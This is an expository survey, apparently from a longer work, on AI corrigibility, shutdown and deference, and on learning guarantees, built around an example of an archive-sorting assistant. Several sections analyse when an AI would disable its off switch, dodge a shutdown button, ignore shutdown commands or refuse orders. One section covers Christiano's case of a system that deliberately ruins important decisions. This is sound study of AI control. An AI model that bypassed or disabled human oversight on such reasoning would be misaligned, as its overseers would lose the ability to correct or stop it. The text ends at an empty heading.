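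Designers could make the assistant more uncertain by telling it that the owner's behaviour is almost pure noise. It would then go on deferring however many duplicates she binned, but it would also stop learning which folders to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

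The game also doesn't count the attention she spends on a review. At 0.90, waiting gains 1.9 points, so if a review subtracted 2 points, the assistant would purge without asking. Garber and colleagues cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results hold only if feedback carries no such penalty.

### When her answer no longer matters

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also concede that, in their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot has another source, it may do better to disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

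Suppose that the owner's old emails would reveal with 95 per cent accuracy whether she wants space, and that she errs one time in ten when she reviews a proposed purge. Waiting for her review is worth 7 − 13 × 0.1 = 5.7, while reading the emails and acting on them is worth 7 − 13 × 0.05 = 6.35. Once the assistant has read the emails, it gains nothing by also waiting for her review. If the emails indicate that she wants space, the probability that she does rises to 0.98, and waiting would be better than purging only if she erred less than about 4 per cent of the time. If they indicate that she wants completeness, the probability that she wants space falls to 0.11, and the assistant leaves the folder alone because the risk that she would approve the purge by mistake is too high.

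Researchers call the general objection the problem of *fully updated deference*, after the title of an Arbital article. An agent that has taken in all the evidence it can get may still be unsure what its principal wants. But if nothing the principal could say would change the agent's choice, its uncertainty gives it no reason to wait. Russell's point about an agent that will never learn more implies that it can average over its remaining hypotheses and act.

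A defender of assistance games can reply that a good assistant should behave this way, because by its own estimates it serves her better by reading the emails than by waiting for her. The defender can add that the assistant will keep finding things to ask her, since she scans new papers and changes her mind about old ones. The first argument holds if the 95 per cent is right, but an owner wants an off switch most when the assistant's estimates are wrong.

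### When the hypotheses are wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives a robot an order at each step and a robot that decides whether to follow it. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it earns on average compared with following every order. A robot with a correct model never does worse than one that always obeys. It does better if the human isn't perfectly rational, but to do so it must sometimes disobey. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that serve the human best.

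The advantage can turn into a loss if the robot's model is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated choices among ten actions, with rewards that depended on ten features of each action. A robot whose model also included irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the right model, but it still eventually reached the maximum advantage. When the model left out features that the human cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that simply followed orders.

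A robot of this kind never follows an order that no preference in its model could justify. Suppose the archive's owner orders the assistant to delete every copy of her private letters, but neither of its hypotheses allows for her valuing privacy. The assistant will treat the order as a mistake and refuse, however often she repeats it. A designer who isn't sure whether privacy matters to the owner should therefore include it in the model.

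Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen each action itself if that order had been its only evidence. If its features are right, a robot that picks the preferences under which the order was most likely should nearly always agree with the order. If it often disagrees, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when they weren't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

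*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that this test can't catch. Suppose the assistant uses one label, "remove", for both moving a file to an external drive and permanently deleting it. It watches the owner move files to the drive, correctly predicts each of her choices and passes the test, but when it takes over, it deletes the files instead.

Carey's main example is a sign error in the reward function. If a programmer typed 20 instead of −20 for purging under the completeness hypothesis, the assistant would value purging at 13 and waiting for a faultless veto at 7. Even if it became certain that she wants completeness, it would still purge, because neither hypothesis now counts a purge as bad.

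In Carey's version, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, while a safe action is always worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes the −50 look like +54. That robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, so she loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, which lowers her average result by 2.5 per game. Since she can never win more than 2 in a game, no strategy gives her a positive expected result. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it.

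If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey that command, she can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it disobeys. She then gets 1 from nine robots in ten and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9. But this fails if the robot can avoid the button. Carey considers giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, and finds that working robots then shut down as well and produce nothing. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works only if avoiding the button leaves it worse off, and if the detour brings even a tiny benefit, the robot takes it.

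The theorem about a rational human's veto doesn't apply to Carey's robot, because it assumes the robot's beliefs are correct. A designer could add the sign error to the list of hypotheses, but Carey argues that the designer would have to do the same for every mistake that could matter, and that no real machine could reason about all of them. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. This seems right for serious mistakes, although Carey leaves open how to build a system without that incentive.

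*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives four conditions that together ensure that an agent in a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game shuts down when a vigilant human would want it to. One is that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and another is that the agent knows everything she has observed. An assistant that can't see the pencilled note she is looking at doesn't meet the second condition.

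### When each player knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and show that a robot may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their example, she wants to delete some files with the assistant's help. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. If the code runs, the payoffs are:

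| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, but the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is higher than with any other pair of policies.

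The assistant can easily fix the problem in this example by telling her which type of code it has. She can then approve only the two good combinations, and the payoff rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that can pass on everything it has seen can always defer. But when the assistant can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more possible message can, in some games, change its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

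Telling the human more can also make the assistant defer less. In another version of the game, she has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code comes in two types. If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant waits for her whichever type of code it has, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the best policy is to wait with one type of code and run the other without asking, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. Garber and colleagues say they don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

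Garber and colleagues say the human may object to these policies, even though they give her the highest possible payoff, because the payoff function may not express everything she cares about. For example, she may care about how the assistant reaches its decisions as well as the result.

### Deference for its own sake

Suppose the owner dislikes any permanent deletion she hasn't approved, even a correct one, and that this lowers the deletion's value by 3 points. At a probability of 0.99, the information from her possible veto adds only 0.2 points. But purging without her approval is worth 9.7 − 3 = 6.7, while waiting is worth 9.9, so the assistant waits even though it is almost sure what she will say. This reason to wait remains as the assistant learns more about the folder, which makes it an answer to the problem of fully updated deference.

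The preference for being asked is a weaker answer to Carey because it is another number that the programmer may get wrong or leave out. Even when it is included correctly, the assistant will go ahead without asking if it expects more than 3 points of benefit from doing so.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to make deference impossible to outweigh. The agent has five separate utility functions. In order of importance, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weighted sum is

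$$U=\alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5,$$

with gaps between the weights that are large enough to stop a lower goal from overriding a higher one. $U_1$ is +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. The task utility $U_5$ stays between −B and B.

In the archive example, B is 20. Weights of 120, 80, 60, 50 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions if every irreversible step receives the full caution penalty of −1. Purging without approval would then lose 240 points of deference, and no result for the folder could gain more than 40. The assistant therefore waits whether the probability is 0.70 or 0.99. A sign error in the task utility no longer makes it bypass her, although a sign error in $U_1$ would. Some part must still be correct, but it is smaller than in an ordinary assistance game, much as Carey wanted.

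Waiting for approval doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that an agent can accept correction perfectly and still do harm on average, as when an assistant always waits for an owner who approves everything. Nayebi also proves that an agent can resist correction and do good on average. The expected benefit of an assistant that accepts correction can't be negative if the owner stops every action that looks worse than switching the assistant off, and if switching it off at the start isn't harmful on average. The optimal agent also waits at every opportunity, because the model leaves out the owner's time. If she had a hundred folders to sort, she would have to approve a hundred proposals, and she wanted the assistant to save her that work.

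Nayebi also shows that an agent that has learned its utilities imperfectly has at most a Cε chance of failing in one step, where ε combines the errors in learning and planning, and C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. With the archive weights, C is 1/6, so the bound guarantees a failure rate below 5 per cent only if ε is below 0.3. That is demanding when the total score can vary by 530 points, because ε counts four times the largest error over all possible histories.

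The theorem for many steps is much harder to apply. It requires the safety margin for each of three goals to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects can't be larger than the fourth weight, and $B_{\max}$ is always more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, meaning the assistant cares less than a ninth as much about the next folder as about this one. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but this raises both sides of the condition. As stated, the many-step result doesn't cover an assistant that plans ahead, though the one-step result is a useful design for an assistant that puts approval first.

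### Scaling up, and asking in practice

The archive has two hypotheses, and most assistance games solved before *AssistanceZero* (2025) weren't much larger. That paper describes earlier work as using around ten or fewer reward parameters, small two-dimensional grids and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has about 10^400 possible goals, which are meant to be closer to what people want from a real assistant. No computer could store a separate probability for each goal, so an assistant has to represent its uncertainty more compactly. *AssistanceZero* builds on methods for solving large games and modelling human behaviour. The size of its environment answers the complaint that assistance games only work for toy problems with few goals, but Carey's objection still applies, because even a very long list can leave out what the owner wants.

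Most assistants in use today are language models that nobody has explicitly trained to solve an assistance game, but researchers can still test whether they ask when a request is unclear. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from tasks with complete instructions and gives the agent a tool for questioning a simulated user. Only the tool has access to the original instructions. The benchmark records how often agents ask, how many questions they use and how much each question improves the result. It also varies how burdensome the agent believes a question to be, to test whether agents respond to the same trade-off as the archive assistant.

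*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports how often three models asked the user questions in practice. Each model worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information and could ask at any time.

| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
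| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | never asked |

Every task was missing some information, so a model that never asks is guessing. That isn't always a mistake, because the model may guess correctly, and a model that asks in half its sessions may be asking the wrong questions. The timing is more worrying, because when GPT-5.2 did ask, it had on average already taken 43 per cent of its actions. This would matter little for a draft report, but an archive assistant that first checked with its owner after going through 43 of 100 folders might already have deleted the letters. These figures are for older models and may not hold for their successors.

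Findings about how a model handles ambiguous or missing information may not hold when the same model runs in different software. *AM-Bench* (2026) adapts 48 tasks to test how agents behave in these situations, and pairs each model with different harnesses, the programs that supply a model's context and run its tools. The same change of harness can raise one model's success rate and lower another's. Someone who wants to know whether an assistant will check before deleting her letters therefore has to test the whole product, with the deletion tool connected to a copy of the letters.

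## Bounded loss for universal predictors

An assistant that seldom asks what its owner wants will learn it largely by making mistakes. Those mistakes can still have a bound, even though the assistant doesn't know at the start which of its hypotheses is true. The basic proofs are for a passive learner, which repeatedly makes a prediction and then sees the right answer, and whose predictions don't affect what happens next.

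### Ten mistakes for 1,024 hypotheses

Suppose the archive holds ten kinds of file, and for each kind the owner wants the assistant to either keep or delete duplicates. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 possible rules, one of which is hers. For each folder, the assistant predicts what she wants, and she then tells it the answer.

The assistant follows the majority vote of the rules that have been right so far. When the majority is wrong, the assistant discards the rules that voted with it, which are at least half of those remaining. At most 512 rules survive the first mistake and 256 the second, and after ten mistakes only hers can be left. More generally, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) shows that majority voting over K hypotheses makes at most log₂ K mistakes if one of them is perfect. This limit holds even if someone arranges the folders to cause mistakes. No method can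 guarantee fewer than ten here, because the assistant might guess wrong on the first folder of every kind.

An assistant that makes fewer mistakes can still be worse for the owner. Suppose that only folder 500 of 1,024 holds letters worth keeping, and that each hypothesis names a different folder as the precious one. An assistant that follows the majority of surviving hypotheses makes only one mistake, purging the letters, because nearly all of those hypotheses favor purging any given folder. An assistant that always trusts the first surviving hypothesis on its list needlessly keeps folders 1 to 499, then correctly keeps the letters. The owner would much prefer this second assistant, even though it makes 499 mistakes.

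### When no hypothesis is perfect

Majority voting eliminates a hypothesis after a single error, so if the owner once gives the wrong answer by accident, the assistant discards the best rule it has. Weighted voting instead gives each hypothesis a starting weight. The assistant follows the answer with more total weight behind it, then halves the weight of every hypothesis that was wrong.

When the vote is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, and halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. If the weights add up to 1 at the start, the total after *M* mistakes is therefore at most (3/4)^*M*. A hypothesis that started with weight *w* and has erred *m* times still has weight *w*/2^*m*, and the total can't be smaller than that. Combining the two facts gives

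$$M\le\frac{m+\log_2(1/w)}{\log_2(4/3)}\approx2.41\,\big(m+\log_2(1/w)\big).$$

If the assistant has 1,024 equally weighted rules and the best one makes 20 mistakes, the assistant makes at most 72. If one rule is perfect, the limit is 24 mistakes, compared with the limit of ten that majority voting guarantees.

The list of hypotheses can be infinite. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) gives the *i*-th hypothesis a starting weight of 1/(*i*(*i*+1)), and these weights add up to 1. The thousandth hypothesis gets about a millionth of the total, so if that hypothesis makes no mistakes, the learner makes at most 48.

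A multiplier of 2.41 does not give a no-regret guarantee. If the best rule is wrong about one folder in ten, the formula allows the assistant to be wrong about nearly one in four indefinitely. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses a gentler penalty, multiplying the weight of a wrong hypothesis by 1 − ε. It finds that the best ε for *N* hypotheses is $\sqrt{\log N/m}$, where *m* is the number of mistakes the best hypothesis makes. The learner can achieve the same asymptotic bound without knowing *m* in advance. A small ε brings the multiplier close to 2, and following a hypothesis drawn at random, in proportion to its weight, brings it close to 1. If the best of 1,024 rules errs 100 times, the randomised assistant can expect at most about 153 mistakes.

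### Solomonoff's mixture and Hutter's bound

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a list that contains every computer program. Each hypothesis ν now assigns a probability to every possible record of observations $x_{1:n}$, and the learner predicts with the weighted average

$$\xi(x_{1:n})=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:n}).$$

In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter recommends giving each hypothesis $\nu$ the weight $w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$, so each extra bit of program length halves the weight.

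If the truth μ is deterministic, the mistake bound has a short proof. Whenever the learner predicts the mixture's most probable outcome and is wrong, the mixture had assigned the actual outcome a probability of at most one half. Ten mistakes therefore reduce the mixture's probability for the whole record to 1/1,024 or less. But that probability cannot fall below $w_\mu$, because μ is part of the average and assigns the record a probability of 1. The learner therefore makes at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ mistakes. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the bound is ten mistakes, and with Hutter's weights, it is one mistake for each bit of the true program.

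If chance plays a part, even someone who knew μ would sometimes lose. Hutter scales every loss to lie between 0 and 1 and compares the learner's expected total $L_\xi$ with the total $L_\mu$ of a predictor that knows the truth:

$$L_\xi-L_\mu\le D+\sqrt{4L_\mu D+D^2},\qquad D\le\ln\frac1{w_\mu}.$$

*D* is the total expected divergence between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, *D* is at most 6.93. If the informed predictor loses 100 in total, the learner loses at most about 60 more. If the informed predictor loses 10,000, the learner loses at most about 534 more, or about 5 per cent of the informed predictor's loss. The extra loss is guaranteed to stay below a fixed limit only if the informed predictor's total loss does too.

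The formula depends only on the true hypothesis's initial weight, not on the number of hypotheses. The list can therefore be infinite, but an owner with complicated preferences gets a weaker guarantee. Two hundred words of plain text take up roughly 10,000 bits. If her preferences took that many bits to describe, the limit would be 10,000 mistakes, which is no protection in an archive of 10,000 folders. Compressing the text might reduce the limit to a couple of thousand.

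The theory also addresses when the mistakes occur. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), if a deterministic program generates the sequence, the probability the mixture assigns to a wrong next symbol at step *t* is below 1/*t* for all but a vanishing fraction of steps. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* studies bounds on the loss that remains after the learner has seen some data. These bounds depend on how much of the true program the data have left undetermined, but they need extra terms because the total loss is bounded only in expectation, and an unlucky history can leave more loss to come.

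Hutter also relaxes realizability slightly. If μ is not on the list but a close approximation is, the bound still holds with the total divergence between the two added to *D*. But the approximation has to be very close. Suppose the true chance that the owner keeps a file is always 81 per cent, and under the nearest hypothesis it is 80 per cent. This gap adds about 3 to *D* after 10,000 files and more than 300 after a million.

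No computer can calculate Solomonoff's mixture exactly. A program can approximate it, but can't calculate how close its approximation is. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) adds that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which it fails. A program that succeeds on every hypothesis up to *n* bits long must have a length roughly proportional to *n*. Real learners can therefore have guarantees of this kind only for restricted lists of hypotheses.

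### Seeing only how one's own choice turned out

These limits are low because the learner can score every hypothesis after every observation. Once the owner says what she wanted for one folder, the assistant can check all 1,024 rules against her answer, including the ones it didn't follow.

Now suppose the hypotheses are 1,024 ways of arranging the whole archive, and she likes exactly one. If she says only yes or no to each arrangement the assistant tries, it may try 1,023 wrong ones. If she instead showed it the right one after its first attempt, it would make at most one mistake. With only yes-or-no feedback, the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the number of hypotheses rather than with its logarithm.

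When the assistant is told only whether its answer was right, the guarantee weakens as the number of possible answers grows. If the only choices are "keep" and "purge", learning that one is wrong reveals that the other is right, so no information is lost. If the assistant must put each file in one of 50 drawers, the most popular drawer may have only a fiftieth of the surviving hypotheses behind it, and being told "wrong" eliminates only those. Voting over 1,024 hypotheses then guarantees at most 343 mistakes instead of ten. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) shows that with |*Y*| possible answers and a perfect hypothesis, this limited feedback multiplies the error rate by at most 8|*Y*| log |*Y*|. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) proves a similar result for learners that randomise, so randomising doesn't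 remove the increase in the worst case.

When no hypothesis is perfect, the price can be surprisingly small. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, prove that the lowest regret anyone can guarantee over *T* rounds, with *K* possible answers and |*H*| hypotheses, is about

$$\min\big\{|H|+\sqrt T,\ \sqrt{KT\log|H|}\big\},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million files, 50 drawers and 1,024 hypotheses, the smaller expression is |*H*| + √*T*, or about 2,000. The learner pays once for the length of its list, and after that its regret grows about as fast as if it saw every answer. With a million hypotheses the other expression is smaller, at about 26,000, and the number of drawers matters again.

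These results assume that the learner is at least told whether it was right. But the archive's owner may never notice that a scan is missing, and then the assistant gets no feedback.

### Guarantees as assumptions about AI

*Online guarantees and AI control*, an Arbital essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, uses these bounds to reason about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Christiano is interested in claims such as "if we had an AI that could predict well, we could build an AI that helps people well". Proving such a claim requires defining "predict well", which Christiano defines as predicting about as well as the best predictor in some comparison class, such as all the strategies that a living human could carry out.

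A *batch* guarantee applies after training. If the system has trained on enough examples, its expected performance on a new one from the same source is close to that of the best predictor in the class. Christiano thinks this guarantee is almost impossible to use rigorously, because the data a system encounters in the world usually differ from its training data. For example, an assistant trained on its owner's receipts has no batch guarantee on her father's letters.

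Under an *online* guarantee, the system's total score is close to that of the best fixed predictor in the class for any sequence of data, however much the data change. Weighted voting already achieves this for a finite class, so assuming such a guarantee isn't far-fetched. Christiano concedes that the assumption describes real algorithms poorly, even those designed to satisfy it, but he prefers it to an informal idea of a good predictor.

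Christiano calls regret small when it grows with the logarithm of the size of the class, and large when it grows in proportion to the size. Prediction has small regret because the next observation shows how well every predictor would have done. Reinforcement learning generally has large regret because a learner may not recognise a good strategy before trying it. An argument about safe AI that assumes small regret may therefore fail if the system has to try strategies to find out how good they are.

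### Credit earned on trivia

Christiano then shows that an online guarantee alone is probably too weak for most of these arguments. Suppose a system must answer 1,000 trivial questions, such as whether the last digit of a camera's file number is odd or even, and 100 important ones about what the owner wants. The best human predictor can only guess at the trivia and gets 500 wrong, along with 10 of the important questions. The system has found a pattern in the file numbers, so it gets all the trivia right, but it gets every important question wrong. It has made 100 mistakes to the human's 510, so it easily satisfies a guarantee of matching human predictors.

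In Christiano's version, the system gives itself a point for each trivial detail it predicts well and uses up a point each time it chooses to ruin an important decision. He calls this behaviour very unnatural, and only a hostile system would plan it. However, ordinary training could produce a milder version without any plan, since a system trained mostly on trivia may get very good at trivia and stay poor at everything else.

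Christiano proposes also comparing the system with simple modifications of itself, such as a human who can consult it. She could accept its answers about file numbers and use her own judgement about the letters, which would leave her with 10 mistakes in total. If the guarantee limits the system to 7 more mistakes than she makes with its help, it can make at most 17, so success at trivia can no longer make up for failure elsewhere.

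Christiano calls this approach "unsatisfying", and it doesn't protect the most important decisions. The 7 extra mistakes can still occur on any decision, so if only five decisions matter, the guarantee allows the system to get all five wrong. Giving important questions more weight in the score doesn't solve this, because Hutter's bound measures regret in units of the largest possible loss. If losing the letters is the largest loss, the bound still allows several losses of that size.

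### Questions nobody can check

Christiano is sceptical of plans for safe AI that would train a predictor on questions with known answers and then ask it questions whose answers nobody knows. Many models fit the training answers equally well, so the predictor may learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the correct one. He thinks Solomonoff induction may well do this.

In the archive, the hypotheses "what she will say about this folder" and "what she would want if she remembered what was in it" agree on every folder she remembers. They disagree about an old envelope that she thinks is junk but that holds a letter from her father. An assistant that predicts her reply will answer "purge", and because her reply is the only feedback, the count of mistakes stays at zero. A bound on prediction errors therefore limits errors about her preferences only as far as the evidence reflects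 those preferences.

An online guarantee can still cover a learner that gets little feedback. If the comparison class contains people who can learn from a few thousand labelled pictures and billions of unlabelled ones, a system that matches them must learn from unlabelled pictures too. But the system still needs some labels. If nobody can produce an example where the correct answer differs from the one a person would give, nobody can test which of the two the system has learned.

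### When the predictor starts to act

Hutter's bound already covers some decisions. In his example, someone chooses between an umbrella and sunglasses, and the choice doesn't affect the weather. But a purge does affect what the assistant sees next, because the folder is then empty and the owner may be upset. The assistant's record also now contains its own actions, along with the owner's replies.

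Ortega extends Solomonoff's mixture to such records. Each hypothesis is a program that generates both actions and observations, and the agent draws its next action from the mixture of the hypotheses' suggestions. Ortega's central rule is that the agent's own actions are choices and don't count as evidence. After actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$ and observations $o_1,\dots,o_t$, the weight of hypothesis *p* is

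$$w(p\mid\text{history})\ \propto\ w(p)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(o_k\mid\text{earlier history},a_k).$$

The probabilities that *p* gave to the agent's actions don't appear in the product.

If the assistant counted its own actions as evidence, it could become more confident in a program just by acting. Suppose two programs are equally likely and predict the same replies from the owner, but one purges 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The assistant samples an action, which happens to be a purge. Counting that as evidence would raise the first program's probability to 90 per cent, and a second purge would raise it to nearly 99 per cent, although the owner has said nothing. Under Ortega's rule, the two programs stay equally likely. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) investigates the contrasting approach for AIXI, in which the same rules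 are used to explain the agent's actions and its observations.

If the assistant's own actions aren't evidence, it needs another way to learn how to act. In Ortega's model, a coin flip decides whether the owner or the assistant handles each case, and the assistant settles how it would act before it learns the result. When the owner handles a case, the assistant sees what she did and can treat it as evidence. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on what she would do, the cases she handles are representative of the ones the assistant handles.

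Ortega proves that the total expected divergence between the agent's choices and those she would have made in its place is at most $r\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the starting weight of the true program and $r$ is the highest odds that the agent handles any given case. If her choices are deterministic, the same bound applies to the expected number of mismatches. With 1,024 equally likely programs, an assistant that handles half of the folders can expect at most about 6.9 mismatches, and one that handles nine in ten can expect at most about 62.

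The proof no longer applies if the owner steps in whenever her memory of a folder includes something the assistant can't see, because the folders left to the assistant then differ from those it learned from. What the assistant learned may also not carry over if it can tell in advance which folders will be left to it. Ortega states that the results aren't safety guarantees, because they limit how far the agent departs from what someone else would have done, not the consequences. If the owner would have purged the letters by mistake, an assistant that copies her perfectly will purge them too.

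## Universal strategies for serving an unknown partner

The assistant could try one way of working after another and keep the first that satisfies the owner, instead of copying her. Theoretical computer scientists have studied when this method succeeds and how many times it can fail first. They started with computers that need each other's help but don't share a protocol.

Claude Shannon's theory of communication deals with sending messages over a noisy line and assumes that the two ends have already agreed on a code. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) drops that assumption. It treats communication as a means to a goal, so two parties understand each other well enough if the goal is achieved.

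Juba and Sudan began this work in 2008 with a single goal, which was for a weak computer to get a powerful one to solve a problem without being programmed with the language in which the powerful one takes requests. They showed that the weak computer can do this for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. The powerful computer must be helpful and able to solve the hardest problems in that class. The method can't work for problems outside PSPACE. The weak computer requests a proof of each answer, so it can detect misunderstandings without having to trust the other machine.

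### Printing without knowing the protocol

In the general theory, a *user* wants something done and a *server* may be able to help. Everything else, including the documents and the printed pages, belongs to the *world*. In each round, every party reads its incoming messages, updates its memory and sends new messages. A *referee* decides from the world's history alone whether the user has achieved the goal. The goal consists of the referee's rule and the ways the world may behave, so it does not depend on which user and server are working together.

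Many goals consist of an endless series of jobs, called sessions. Goldreich and colleagues count the series as a success if only finitely many sessions fail. A printer that ruins fifty pages and then works perfectly meets this standard, but one that keeps ruining one page in every million forever does not.

In the printing example, the computer receives one bit per round from the world, and the printer has to output that bit two rounds later. Suppose printer A prints each bit as it arrives, while printer B swaps 0 and 1. A computer that sends every bit unchanged succeeds with A, and one that swaps the bits first succeeds with B. No single strategy succeeds with both if the computer gets no information about what was printed. If it receives feedback from the world on whether the last bit was right, it can start by sending bits unchanged and switch to swapping them after the first failure.

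A server is *helpful* if some user strategy achieves the goal with it from every starting state of the server and the world. A user strategy is *universal* for a class of servers if it achieves the goal with every server in the class. Both printers are helpful, and the computer that changes its method after a failure is universal for the pair.

### Telling whether it worked

*Sensing* is a yes-or-no signal that the user computes from what it can see, and it must be both safe and viable. It is *safe* if it can't keep reporting success while the user keeps missing the goal. It is *viable* if, for each server, some strategy makes it report success from some point onwards. Juba's *Compatibility among Diversity* points out that a signal that is always yes is viable but unsafe, while one that is always no is safe but not viable.

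Sensing doesn't have to detect every success. In one of Juba's examples, a user controls a warehouse robot remotely and can't see the delivery point, so the user may not know that a parcel has arrived. This is acceptable as long as the user can get confirmation, such as by clearing the view or asking another robot.

Sometimes the designer has to add the signal that shows whether a strategy is working. Juba describes network software that could adapt to a new packet format. The basic internet protocol never confirms that a packet arrived or that the receiver decoded it correctly, so the software couldn't distinguish a good format from a bad one. Juba's design uses acknowledgements from the protocol above the basic one, and attaches a short code to each message so that the receiver can check the decoding.

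For a goal that consists of one finite job, a universal strategy exists if and only if safe and viable sensing exists, because the user has to know when to stop. For an endless series of jobs, such sensing is sufficient but not always necessary. Goldreich and colleagues give the example of a session that succeeds if the server delivers the right message at any point, whatever else it delivers. The user tries one strategy in the first session, two in the second, and so on. Once the strategies tried include one that works, every later session succeeds, and the user needs no feedback. An assistant could use this method to send its owner many drafts of a letter, one of which she will like. It couldn't use the method to find the right rule for deleting files, because trying another rule doesn't restore the files already deleted.

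Safety is a demanding requirement when the class of servers is large. Goldreich and colleagues prove that if sensing reports failures promptly with every helpful server, it must also do so with every unhelpful one. Suppose sensing did not report failures promptly with some unhelpful server. Someone could then build a server that responds to short messages in the same way but helps any user who pads its messages with extra symbols. The new server counts as helpful because some user succeeds with it, but sensing would still miss the original user's failures, which contradicts the assumption.

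### Working down the list

With safe and viable sensing, Goldreich and colleagues can build a universal user from a list of strategies that includes one that works with each server:

1. Run the first strategy on the list.
2. Ignore reports of failure for a set grace period, because they may be about damage that an earlier strategy left behind.
3. After that, move to the next strategy as soon as sensing reports a failure.

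The user can't stay forever with a strategy that keeps failing, because safe sensing will eventually report the failures. It also never abandons a strategy for which sensing is viable, because sensing reports no failures after the grace period. A strategy that works is somewhere on the list, so the user either reaches it or settles on an earlier one that also works. If viable sensing occasionally gives a false alarm, the user can go through the list in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that it retries a good strategy it rejected by mistake.

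This argument shows that the number of failures is finite. To calculate a limit, let $B_j$ be the grace period for strategy *j*, and assume that the same number limits how late sensing reports a failure and how many failures it may overlook. If sensing meets these limits without exception and strategy *i* works, the expected number of failures is at most

$$2B_i+4\sum_{j<i}B_j.$$

If every $B_j$ is 3, the limit is 114 failures when the tenth strategy is the first that works, and 11,994 when the thousandth is. A user with a good idea of what the server expects can therefore reduce the limit to 6 by listing the strategy most likely to work first, if the guess is right.

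Goldreich and colleagues see this result as support for acting on an uncertain hypothesis. They write that "false hypotheses cause only a bounded amount of damage", whereas someone who waits for certainty may wait forever. That is close to the claim an archive assistant would need, but the theorem bounds only the number of failed rounds, not how bad each failure is.

The theorem also assumes that the user can recover from its failures. A server is helpful only if success is possible from any starting state, including the state left by the first nine strategies. *Brief Announcement* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) makes a similar condition explicit by considering only *forgiving* goals, in which every finite history can still be extended to a successful one. Printing is forgiving if a wrong format can at worst waste paper, but not if it can destroy the only printer.

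Recovery is easier if the user can reset the server to its original state, which stops earlier mistakes from affecting later sessions. Goldreich and colleagues show that such a user can also avoid some failures by experimenting. Between real jobs, it tries its current strategy on small invented ones. If the strategy fails on some small job, the user may discover this before the strategy has ruined many large ones. The total number of failures then depends on the size of the smallest job that exposes each bad strategy, and the experiments take at most a constant fraction of the user's time.

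### Why the list can be too long

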